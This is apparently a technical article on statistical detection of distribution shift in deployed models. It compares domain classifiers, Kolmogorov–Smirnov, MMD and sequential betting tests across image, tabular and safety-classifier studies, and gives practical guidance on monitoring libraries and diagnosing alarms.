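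The domain classifier was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network. It was trained on half of the source and target images, and the other half was used for a binomial test. The task model was a separate ResNet-18. One detector used its softmax outputs (the ten class probabilities), and another used only its predicted labels.

The remaining detectors used raw pixels or 32 numbers computed from them. Principal component analysis projects each image onto the 32 directions in which the images vary most, while a random projection uses random directions. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, supplied another set of 32 numbers. Rabanser and colleagues also tried an untrained autoencoder.

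For most representations they ran two tests. The first, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares one number at a time. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0.383 for the one-unit sensor error. To combine K such tests they used the Bonferroni correction, which raises an alarm only if at least one p-value is below α/K. The second test, the MMD, compares all the numbers jointly. Because it requires a lot of computation, they used at most 1,000 target images with it. For predicted labels they used a chi-squared test on the class counts. The significance level α was always 5%.

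They altered 10%, 50% or all of the target images in ten ways and repeated each comparison on five random splits. The table gives the share of shifts each detector found, averaged over both datasets and all the alterations:

| Representation and test | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
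| Predicted labels, chi-squared | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domain classifier, binomial | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Untrained autoencoder, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.55 | – |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.61 | – |
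| Softmax outputs, MMD | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | – |

With 100 target images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on softmax outputs found more than twice as many shifts as the domain classifier. The domain classifier only partly caught up as the sample grew, although Rabanser and colleagues write that it catches up. At 10,000 images, it still found fewer shifts than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels.

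The rates depended heavily on the alteration. For the softmax test they were:

| Change to the target images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 10 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 100 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Rotation 10°, translation 5%, zoom 10% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
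| Rotation 40°, translation 20%, zoom 20% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Rotation 90°, translation 40%, zoom 40% | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial changes, designed to fool the task model | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Removing images of one class | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Removing images of one class, with medium rotation, translation and zoom | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keeping only one class, with medium rotation, translation and zoom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

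*Failing Loudly* lists medium noise as both an easy and a hard shift to detect, but its detection rate of 0.37 at 10,000 images puts it among the hard ones. Shifts were also harder to detect when they affected fewer of the images. With 100 target images, the softmax test detected 64% of shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten.

The tests also flagged a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, where none was expected. The shift appears to be real, since a separate comparison of the sixes in the two sets gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

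### Why the softmax test won

Rabanser and colleagues measured the softmax test's advantage but did not isolate its cause. Their design suggests some possible reasons. The task model had learned from tens of thousands of labelled images before the comparison. Rotation and heavy noise disturb the patterns it uses to recognize digits and objects, so they also disturb its probabilities.

Having only ten outputs also helps. With 100 source and 100 target images, under the standard large-sample formula, an alarm requires a gap of about 0.24 on at least one output. The required gap rises to 0.32 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 0.34 for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. Detecting the same gap therefore takes about twice as much data with 3,072 values as with ten.

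With softmax outputs, the detection rate still depended on the statistical test. Replacing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with the MMD lowered the rate at 1,000 images from 0.70 to 0.50, which was below the MMD's rate on raw pixels.

The domain classifier's main handicap was having to learn the difference between source and target inputs from half the sample, which left only the other half for testing. With ten source and ten target inputs, five of each go to training, and a two-sided binomial test on the other ten detects above-chance accuracy only if the classifier gets at least nine right. Even the best possible classifier for the one-unit sensor error, which is right 69.1% of the time, would do this in only 14% of trials. A network trained on five images of each kind will usually do much worse. The required accuracy falls to 61% with 100 inputs of each kind and to 51% with 10,000.

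The softmax test can use every target input for testing because it was trained earlier on other data. A domain classifier could share this advantage by learning a simple boundary on the task model's features. Rabanser and colleagues trained theirs directly on images, so their results are strong evidence against training a deep domain classifier on a hundred images, but much weaker evidence against domain classifiers that use pretrained features.

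In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment's Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels and on random projections, as well as the MMD test. Their detection rates differed from the originals by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. They did not rerun the softmax test or the domain classifier, so their work does not confirm the result that matters most here. They also found a large difference between the datasets that the averages hide. With 1,000 target images, all three detectors detected every combination of image and label shift on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10.

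### The order reverses on tables

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt say that most deployed models work on tables of records, and they compared detectors on 21 such datasets. As the task model, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 1,000 rows of each dataset. A second random forest served as the domain classifier. They simulated ten kinds of shift, at up to four settings each, and gave the detectors between 10 and 2,000 rows from each sample.

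The next table gives the share of correct decisions. Each dataset contributed ten kinds of shift and one comparison without a shift, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.09.

| Detector | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task model's probabilities, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Each column, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
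| Domain classifier, binomial | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Probabilities and columns combined | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Probabilities and domain classifier combined | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

With ten rows, the three single detectors did little better than one that never raised an alarm. With 100 rows or more, the domain classifier clearly beat the test on the task model's probabilities, the opposite of the result on images. A random forest can learn from a few hundred rows of a table, whereas a ResNet-18 needs far more images. The task models also provided less information here, because they had trained on only 1,000 rows and because, for a problem with two classes, one probability determines the other.

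The domain classifier's advantage came from detecting changes to the columns. With 1,000 rows, it detected small Gaussian noise in every case, compared with 74% for the test on probabilities, and every shift in which the sampling favoured records close to the smaller class, compared with 44%. But it detected none of the shifts that removed 25% or 40% of the largest class, while the test on probabilities detected 23% of them.

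Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt write that a domain classifier isn't designed for label shift, because the distribution of the features stays the same. That explanation is doubtful, since label shift usually changes the inputs too. A likelier reason for missing label shift is that the shift is small. If the largest class makes up 75% of the rows and a quarter of it disappears, its share falls only to 69%. A domain classifier could then be right at most 52.9% of the time. With 1,000 rows in each sample, half of them held out, that is 1.8 standard deviations above chance. With a perfect task model, the predicted share of that class could be compared between the samples using all the rows, and the difference would be 2.9 standard deviations.

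Since the detectors miss different shifts, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt combined them by running two tests and correcting for the number of tests. They also adapted the significance level to each dataset, by running the tests on 100 random splits of the source data and choosing the level that gave 5% false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, which is too strict for related tests, lowers the level to 0.025 for two-class problems, while the adapted level averaged 0.089. In the table, only the combined detectors use adapted levels, so part of their lead over the single detectors comes from the adaptation. A domain classifier given the task model's predictions as extra columns scored 0.63 at 1,000 rows, slightly below the plain domain classifier, even with an adapted level.

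### Domain classifiers on learned features

Two studies from 2026 ran the classifier test on features that a pretrained network extracted from the inputs. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, studied a model that recognizes tumours in images of tissue. The model computes 512 features per image. Their source images came from three hospitals that used the same scanner, and their target images came from two hospitals with other scanners. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each target hospital and trained a logistic classifier, which has a flat boundary, to tell each batch from the source images.

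The classifier's AUC was about twice its value for batches from the original hospitals. If that baseline was close to 0.5, as it should be without a shift, the classifier separated training from test inputs almost perfectly. MMD and two other distance measures also rose sharply for both hospitals. The shifts were so obvious that we can't use this study to rank the detectors by sensitivity.

The choice of representation can affect what an analyst learns from an alarm. At one new hospital, the task model's AUC fell by about 0.25 and its tumour probabilities moved toward 0.5. At the other, its AUC rose slightly and its probabilities moved toward 0 and 1. An analyst looking only at the image features would have found a large shift at both hospitals, but the model's outputs indicated which one had the problem. Two hospitals are too few to establish a rule, and the 20 batches from each do not count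 as separate cases.

In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether two sets of road tests of a self-driving car had presented similar situations. Some of the shifts were subtle, which made them harder to detect. Each record covers 10 to 15 seconds in which another vehicle cuts in front of the car. A network reduced each record to 64 numbers, and a small neural network was trained to tell the two sets apart using those numbers. Its accuracy was 53.3% between different weeks in the same region and 66.5% between different regions in the same week. The software version was the same throughout, so the differences mostly reflect the traffic and roads.

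With few training examples, the accuracy on the weaker shift, between weeks, dropped toward chance, while the accuracy on the shift between regions stayed fairly stable. The type of classifier mattered less. Lu and colleagues tried six, from logistic regression to random forests, and all separated the regions more accurately than the weeks. In a further comparison, accuracy stayed between 54% and 56% when the size or training of the representation changed.

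Training the network to produce the 64 numbers took about two weeks on one high-end processor, but every comparison then used the same network. The network received positions, speeds and road features rather than camera images, so the detector would miss a dirty lens unless the dirt affected those measurements.

Lu and colleagues compared their test with Kolmogorov–Smirnov, the MMD and the Wasserstein distance only on synthetic data with one variable and 20,000 values per sample. All four tests detected both simulated shifts. Three of them used permutation tests with so few shuffles that their p-values, 0.012 and 0.016, were the smallest possible. The comparison therefore doesn't show which test is most sensitive.

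### Comparisons without a domain classifier

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) supports using pretrained features when target inputs are scarce, although it did not test a domain classifier. Almansour and Tonguz trained networks to classify aerial photographs, then tested them on photographs from other collections, where one network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Applied to that network's features, the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up squared gaps between cumulative distributions, flagged most groups of only 16 shifted images. A detector based on the Hellinger distance between distributions needed larger groups. These detection rates count only shifted groups, so interpreting them also requires the rate of false alarms on unshifted groups.

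Pullu and colleagues mentioned the domain classifier as part of *Failing Loudly* but did not run one. Besides rerunning the image tests, they studied a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, in which they artificially changed a label column. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on single columns reported a shift in every comparison, whether or not the researchers had introduced one. Two columns contained identifiers, one with about 5.9 million distinct values, and the reference rows came from a different part of the data than the new rows. The resulting gap of about 0.20 was much larger than the gap of 0.06 in the label column. A domain classifier would probably have learned to recognize the identifiers too, so analysts should remove such columns before using either method.

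An approximate MMD did better on the same table. For the larger changes, it flagged 80.4% of the changed stretches of data and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. When the changes affected fewer than 0.6% of the labels, it detected none of them.

Tests on single columns also miss changes in the relationship between columns. Suppose two columns record fair coin flips that are independent in the source but always equal in the target. Each column on its own looks the same in both samples, but a domain classifier that predicts "target" whenever the two flips agree is right 75% of the time. Pullu and colleagues tested synthetic streams in which only the relation between the inputs and the label changed, and they ran the tests on the inputs and the label together. The single-column tests missed every change in two of the five families of streams, while tests that combined the columns found them all.

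### Which detector to use

The sample sizes below are rough guides from these experiments. Subtle shifts can require far more data.

| Detector | Target inputs needed | Cost for each new sample | What an alarm reveals | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the task model's probabilities | Dozens for a large shift, thousands for a subtle one | No training | Which class probabilities changed | Few target images and an accurate task model, or suspected label shift |
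| Chi-squared test on predicted labels | More than for probabilities | No training | Which predictions became more or less common | The model gives only labels |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each column | About 100 or more | No training | Which columns changed | Tables with meaningful columns |
| MMD on pretrained features | Dozens to hundreds | No training, but slow on large samples unless approximated | That the samples differ | Small samples in which relations between features may have changed |
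| Domain classifier on raw inputs | Hundreds for tables, thousands for images | A new classifier | A score for every input, and an estimate of the density ratio | Plenty of data and no clear idea of what might change |
| Domain classifier on pretrained features | Probably fewer than on raw images; the studies above used thousands | A new, small classifier | The same scores, for changes the features preserve | Images or other complex inputs for which a suitable network exists |
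| Tests on both the columns and the task model's probabilities | About 100 or more | No training | Whether the inputs, the outputs or both changed | Tables where the kind of shift is unknown |

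## Testing repeatedly on a stream of data

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm for one unchanged sample in twenty, and a monitor that repeats the test every day has 30 chances a month to do so. If the daily tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.785,

and the expected number is 1.5. Tests that compare each day's inputs with the same source sample aren't fully independent. If that sample happens to be unusual, the false alarms tend to come in runs, although their expected number stays the same.

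The operator can run each test at a level of 0.05/30, or about 0.17%. This keeps the monthly probability of a false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. However, each test needs about 2.3 times as many held-out inputs for 80% power, and the operator has to know the number of tests in advance. At any fixed level, a monitor with no end date will eventually raise a false alarm.

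Suppose the operator pools each day's inputs with all the earlier ones, repeats the test, and stops at the first significant result. Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues (2022) point out in *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* that this can still raise too many false alarms, because ordinary classifier tests assume a sample size known in advance.

### Window length and delay

Most monitors test a window of recent inputs. After a shift, a short window soon contains only shifted inputs, but not many of them. A long window gives the test more power once it contains only shifted inputs, but for some time most of its inputs are from before the shift. If only a fraction f of the target inputs in the window have shifted, a given classifier's margin over chance is f times what it would be if all of them had.

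Suppose the monitor receives 100 held-out inputs a day, half source and half target, and already has the best possible classifier for the faulty sensor. The table gives the probability that the test on a particular day raises an alarm at the 5% level:

| Days since the fault began | 1-unit error, 2-day window | 1-unit error, 10-day window | 0.25-unit error, 2-day window | 0.25-unit error, 10-day window |
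|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.94 |

The short window is better for detecting the large error and the long window for the small one. Repeating the short test on five separate two-day windows would detect the small error with probability 0.93, but if nothing had changed, it would raise at least one false alarm with probability 0.23. An operator who doesn't know what size of shift to expect can test both windows and divide the significance level between them.

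Holding out part of each window for testing lengthens the detection delay. Jang, Park and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. At each step, their domain classifier predicts the origin of one source input and one target input before training on them, so every prediction counts as held-out. The monitor raises an alarm if an exact binomial confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy over the window excludes one half.

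Jang and colleagues tried this on photographs of dogs, with 60 breeds as the source and 60 others as the target. They used features from a pretrained network and a significance level of 1%. After an abrupt shift, the method needed 190 target images to reach a detection rate of 80%, compared with 720 for a version that held out every second input. A deep-kernel test needed 180, but its false-alarm rate was between 1.7% and 2.5%, above the 1% limit.

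The 1% limit applies to each check separately. The monitor checked after every ten images, so a stream of 1,000 images without a shift would contain 100 checks and produce up to one false alarm on average. The classifier's accuracy could also rise above one half even when P = Q if the monitor repeatedly draws source inputs from a small stored set. The classifier can learn to recognize those inputs, while the target inputs are always new.

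### Betting on the origin of each input

A sequential test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks the result. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, build one from a domain classifier. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and uses the classifier to bet at even odds on whether each new input came from P or Q. If P = Q, no strategy makes money on average, so large winnings are evidence of a shift.

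Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, gives a simple version for pairs of inputs:

1. Take one new target input and one unused source input.
2. Using a classifier trained only on earlier pairs, compute for each input the probability h that it came from the target.
3. Multiply the wealth by 4 × h(target input) × [1 − h(source input)].
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. Otherwise, train the classifier on this pair and continue.

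The multiplier in step 3 combines two bets. For each input, the bettor divides all their wealth between "source" and "target" in proportion to the classifier's probabilities, and receives double the amount placed on the right answer. A classifier that always gives a probability of one half leaves the wealth unchanged.

Here is a short run for the sensor that reads one unit too high, with a classifier that already knows the best rule:

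| Pair | Target reading | Source reading | h(target input) | h(source input) | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −0.9 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 2.62 | 3.69 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 1.7 | −1.2 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 2.60 | 7.81 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 13.1 |
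| 7 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 31.5 |

The bettor loses money on pairs 2 and 4, where the source reading is higher than the target reading. The bettor's wealth passes 20 at the seventh pair, and the monitor raises an alarm.

To see why false alarms stay rare, suppose that P = Q and let a be the average of h over this distribution. The two inputs are independent, so the expected multiplier is 4a(1 − a), which is at most 1. This holds at every step, whatever the classifier has learned, because the classifier did not use the new pair before the bet, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1.

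Now let the bettor stop at the first alarm and keep the money. After any number of pairs N, the expected wealth is still at most 1, but every run that has raised an alarm holds at least 1/α. It follows that

(1/α) × P(alarm within N pairs) ≤ 1,

so the probability of a false alarm within N pairs is at most α. Because this is true for every N, it also limits the probability of ever raising one. The general result is called Ville's inequality. It allows the operator to look after every pair, stop early or keep going, and even to replace the classifier with a different kind partway through.

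### How long an alarm takes

The run above was lucky. Ramdas proves that for any valid test on such pairs, the log of the wealth grows by at most 2 × JS(P, Q) per pair on average, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a balanced sample, it is the average of log(2 × the probability that the best domain classifier gives to the true origin). The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and log 2, or 0.693, for distributions that don't overlap.

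For the one-unit sensor error, the divergence is 0.111. Since log 20 is about 3.0, an alarm takes roughly 3.0/0.223, or 13 pairs. An error of 0.25 units takes roughly 190 pairs. For the one-unit error, a bettor who used only the classifier's yes-or-no answers would need about 48% more pairs.

These figures assume the best possible classifier. Ramdas shows that any other classifier reduces the growth rate from its maximum by exactly the classifier's excess logarithmic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the classifier gives a target input an h of 0.01, the bettor loses at least 96% of the wealth on that pair.

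Podkopaev and Ramdas limit such losses by betting only a fraction of the bettor's wealth. The fraction starts at zero, tends to rise after wins and fall after losses, and never exceeds one half. In their simulations with normal distributions, betting everything worked best when the bettor knew the ideal classifier, but adjusting the fraction worked better when the classifier had to learn from the data. They also compared their test with a sequential MMD test on 802 photographs of facial expressions. Both tests eventually detected the difference every time, but the classifier test needed fewer photographs.

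The false-alarm guarantee holds even if both distributions change over time, as long as they stay equal to each other. This is useful for comparing two live streams, such as scans from two hospitals that see the same seasonal illnesses. It doesn't help when the source sample is a fixed archive, because the archived data doesn't change with the seasons.

For data that arrives in daily batches, Pandeva and colleagues multiply e-values. An e-value, such as the multiplier in the betting test, is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when P = Q. They train the domain classifier on all earlier batches and compute the probability it gives to the true origins of the inputs in the new batch. They divide this by the probability that the best constant guess, chosen after seeing the batch, gives to the same origins. The product of these ratios works like the bettor's wealth, with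 the same alarm threshold of 1/α. Choosing the constant afterward makes the test conservative, but it means the operator doesn't need to know the proportions of source and target inputs in advance.

### Shifts that begin late

Jang and colleagues chose not to use a sequential test. They argue that such tests assume the target data is shifted from the start, and that limiting false alarms over all time would rule out any guarantee of detecting a later shift.

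The argument is sound for a window of fixed length. To keep the total probability of a false alarm small over an endless stream, the test must become ever stricter, so its power in each window eventually falls toward zero. A betting test can accumulate evidence for as long as a shift lasts, so it can still detect a late shift that persists, though the delay may be much longer. If an imperfect classifier has reduced the wealth to 0.001 by the time the shift begins, the wealth must grow 20,000-fold to reach 20.

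One remedy is to start a new bettor every day and divide the false-alarm budget among them. If the bettor who starts on day j receives a share 1/[j(j + 1)] of the budget, the shares add up to 1. The bettor who starts on day 30 must then multiply the initial stake by 18,600 instead of 20 to raise an alarm. With the one-unit sensor error, reaching that threshold takes about 44 pairs instead of 13, which is still a short delay.

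An operator who can tolerate an occasional false alarm can simply reset the wealth to 1 at the start of each month. The probability of a false alarm in any given month is then at most 5%, compared with 78.5% for independent daily tests at the 5% level.

### What monitoring libraries do

Three open-source libraries include a domain classifier, but none of their standard alarm rules limits false alarms over a whole stream.

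Alibi Detect trains a new classifier for each batch of target inputs. The user can hold out part of the data or use cross-fitting, according to Seldon's documentation page *Classifier*. By default, the library compares the scores of the two samples with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but it can instead run a binomial test on the yes-or-no predictions. The examples set the p-value threshold at 0.05 for each batch, so the calculation at the start of this section applies to daily use. With cross-fitted scores, even the false-alarm rate for one batch is approximate.

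Another option in Alibi Detect replaces the reference data with the most recent inputs. The detector then compares, say, today's inputs with last week's, so it can miss a slow drift away from the training data.

NannyML's *Domain Classifier* describes computing a cross-validated discrimination value for each chunk of data, on the same scale as an AUC, and raising an alert if the value falls outside the fixed range from 0.45 to 0.65. This range does not correspond to a fixed significance level, so the false-alarm rate depends on the chunk size. If we treat the value as an ordinary held-out AUC and assume a much larger reference sample, a chunk of 50 inputs from an unchanged distribution would trigger an alert about 11% of the time, nearly always because the value is below 0.45. With 1,000 inputs, this would almost never happen.

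The fixed range also means that more data doesn't make the monitor sensitive to small shifts. For a sensor that reads half a unit too high, the best possible AUC is 0.638, so even a large chunk would usually produce no alert. Users who care only about large shifts may want this, and others can change the range.

AutoGluon has a detector that compares a single training table with a single test table. It holds out 30% of the rows, computes the AUC, and obtains a p-value by half-permutation with 1,000 shuffles. The default threshold is 0.01. If the rows are independent, this limits the false-alarm rate of one comparison to 1%, but thirty independent comparisons would raise at least one false alarm with probability 0.26.

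### Monitoring safety classifiers

Developers of language models use safety classifiers to detect harmful prompts. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect when the prompts reaching such a classifier had changed. The study covered four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each simulated stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or known attempts to bypass safety rules.

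The main detector was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the safety classifier's scores in a sliding window of 100 or 200 prompts. Leong also tried an MMD test on the classifier's internal features, a betting test on the scores, and a scan martingale, which runs 50 betting processes with different starting points. None of these detectors was a domain classifier.

Leong ran the main detector on 50 harmless streams, recorded the highest test statistic in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. Unlike a threshold set for a single window, this one accounts for all the windows tested in a stream, but only if the stream is about as long as those 50.

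In 86.8% of 800 runs, the detector raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With the 100-prompt window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The delay depended on both the classifier and the shift. Averaged over both window sizes, the detector using Llama Guard's scores took 94 prompts to detect a change to Singlish, a Singaporean form of English, and 28 to detect adversarial suffixes. With scores from DeBERTa, a much smaller model, it took 32 and 37 prompts, respectively. A threshold or window chosen for one classifier may therefore work poorly for another.

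Leong chose a percentile meant to give a 3% false-alarm rate, but the actual rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across the classifiers. The calibration and control streams shared prompts, so these rates are not an independent check. On more varied traffic, the rate rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated the threshold. The scan martingale had a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, but it detected only 57% to 77% of shifts for the two larger models. Leong tested it on streams resampled from its own reference scores. Its theoretical guarantee covers at most 50 steps and depends on an unproven condition.

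The high detection rate is weak evidence that a monitor would detect a failing safety classifier. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful, while the earlier prompts were harmless, so a safety classifier that worked perfectly would also have produced a large change in scores. In one collection, the software cut the 300 prompts to 1,000 characters each, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of them. An alarm on that collection was mostly a response to the surrounding harmless text.

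After an alarm, Leong used a domain classifier to estimate density ratios for reweighting the calibration data. For three of the four safety classifiers, it separated source from target features perfectly. All the source inputs then received the minimum weight, so the reweighting had no useful effect. The features had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and with more dimensions than examples, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups, even when P = Q. Reducing the features to 32 dimensions made the weights more useful. On the collection of real attempts to bypass safety rules, this raised the share of prediction sets containing the true label by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma.

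## Finding out what separates the two samples

An alarm shows that the source and target samples differ, but not how. The difference could be a new group of patients, a new scanner, or a record number that goes up by one at every visit. The domain classifier has already detected the difference, so examining the classifier is the quickest way to identify it.

### Reading the domain classifier

The analyst can sort the held-out inputs by score and look at those the classifier assigns most confidently to each sample. With images, a few dozen from each end of the list may be enough to reveal a new camera angle or a watermark. But the inputs at the ends are not typical of their sample. If all the target images are slightly darker than the training images and 2% also have a watermark, the watermarked images fill the target end of the list. The analyst may notice the darkening only by comparing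 the average brightness of the two samples, even though it affects far more images.

For tabular data, the analyst can measure a column's importance by shuffling its values among the held-out rows and recording how far the AUC falls. This fails when two columns carry the same information. If the classifier relies on the record number, shuffling the visit date won't lower the AUC, even if the date alone separates the samples perfectly. Retraining without the suspect columns is more reliable because the new classifier has to use the remaining ones.

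Suppose a hospital trained its task model on visits from January to June and now compares them with visits from July. The table has five columns: visit date, record number, age, blood pressure and heart rate. Record numbers follow the order of arrival. The July patients are on average 0.2 standard deviations older, and nothing else about them has changed. If the three measurements are independent and normally distributed, the best possible classifier achieves the following:

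| Columns available | Best possible AUC |
|---|---|
| All five | 1.000 |
| Without visit date | 1.000 |
| Without visit date and record number | 0.556 |
| Without visit date, record number and age | 0.500 |

Removing the date alone has no effect, because the classifier can use the record number instead. Removing both lowers the AUC to 0.556. With 500 held-out visits from each period, that is still 3.1 standard deviations above chance, so the shift in the patients' age is real but small.

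Whether the analyst should ignore a column depends on whether the task model uses it. A date that the model never receives can't directly affect its predictions, but if the model does use the date, every July visit lies outside its training range. Because the analyst chose which columns to remove after seeing the results, the final p-value should be computed on visits that weren't used to make that choice.

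### Tests on subgroups

A classifier's overall accuracy can fail to reveal a shift confined to one subgroup. Suppose only one of ten equally large wards has changed, and the classifier is right 65% of the time there and 50% elsewhere. On 1,000 held-out visits, its overall accuracy is 51.5%, less than one standard deviation above chance. On the 100 visits from the changed ward, its accuracy is 3.0 standard deviations above chance, which is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests.

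Such tests locate the shift but don't measure its effect on the task model. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from the loss instead. If accuracy falls from 85% at one hospital to 83% at another, the difference may look unimportant, but if a tenth of the patients account for all of it, their accuracy has fallen by 20 points. For a subgroup A, Singh and colleagues split the change in average loss into two parts:

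change in A = (E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A].

E₀ and E₁ are averages over source and target inputs. Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) are the task model's expected loss on input x under the source and target relations between input and label. The part in parentheses is the effect of covariate shift, and the rest is the effect of the change in that relation.

Suppose a model errs on 10% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones, and half the source cases in a subgroup are severe. Its error rate there is 20%. If 80% of the target cases are severe, the rate rises to 26%, so covariate shift accounts for 6 points. If the error rate on severe cases also rises to 40%, the total becomes 34%, and the change in the relation between inputs and labels accounts for the other 8 points. Source labels and target inputs are enough to estimate the first 6 points, but estimating the other 8 requires target labels.

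The framework, called SHIFT, tests whether either effect exceeds a preset tolerance τ in any subgroup above a preset minimum size. If one does, SHIFT runs further tests to find the variables responsible. The null hypothesis of each test is that a shift in a given set of variables is enough to explain the loss, and SHIFT flags the set if the test does not reject that hypothesis. A flag is therefore weak evidence when the dataset is small, because the test has little power.

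### When a high score misleads

Identifiers and timestamps are the simplest features that can mislead the analyst. Training a separate classifier on each column reveals most of them, but the analyst also has to check for proxies such as file names, software versions and row order.

Traces of file formats and preprocessing are harder to see. If a hospital saves its old scans without compression and its new ones as JPEGs, a classifier can separate them by compression artefacts without using the anatomy. To check this, the analyst can pass the same scans through both pipelines. If a classifier can tell the two versions apart, the pipelines leave a trace. The analyst can then convert both samples to one format and retrain the classifier to see how well it still separates them. The trace isn't necessarily harmless, since the task model may react to it too.

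Duplicates can produce an alarm even when P = Q. Suppose 10% of the held-out inputs have an exact copy from the same sample in the training part. A classifier that memorizes its training inputs gets that 10% right and, on average, half of the others, for an expected accuracy of 55%. With 1,000 held-out inputs, that is 3.2 standard deviations above chance by the binomial formula. Keeping all copies of an input in the same part of the split prevents this.

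Many rows per patient or user cause the same problems as many frames per video. All the rows from one patient belong in the same part of the split, and even then the binomial p-value is too small. With m held-out rows per patient and a correlation ρ between the correctness of two predictions for the same patient, the variance of the accuracy is

[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (4n)

instead of 1/(4n). An accuracy of 54% on 1,000 independent rows gave p ≈ 0.006. If the rows come from 20 patients with 50 rows each, and ρ is only 0.1, the variance is 5.9 times larger and p rises to about 0.15. Permuting the origin labels of whole patients accounts for this without an estimate of ρ.

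### Adversarial validation

Contestants in machine-learning competitions often receive labelled training data and unlabelled test data from a different distribution. If they validate their models on a random part of the training data, the scores can be far too optimistic. Many therefore train a domain classifier to tell the two sets apart, a practice called adversarial validation. An AUC near 0.5 suggests that a random validation set is adequate. If the AUC is much higher, they use the classifier to find the training examples that look most like test data, and hold those out for choosing between models.

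A validation set made up of only the highest-scoring training examples overshoots the test distribution. In the running example, the training inputs have mean 0 and the test inputs have mean 1, but the tenth of the training inputs that look most like test inputs have mean 1.76. Weighting a random validation set by the density ratio would give the correct mean of 1 in expectation. Neither method helps if the relation between inputs and labels has changed, or if no training example resembles the test data.

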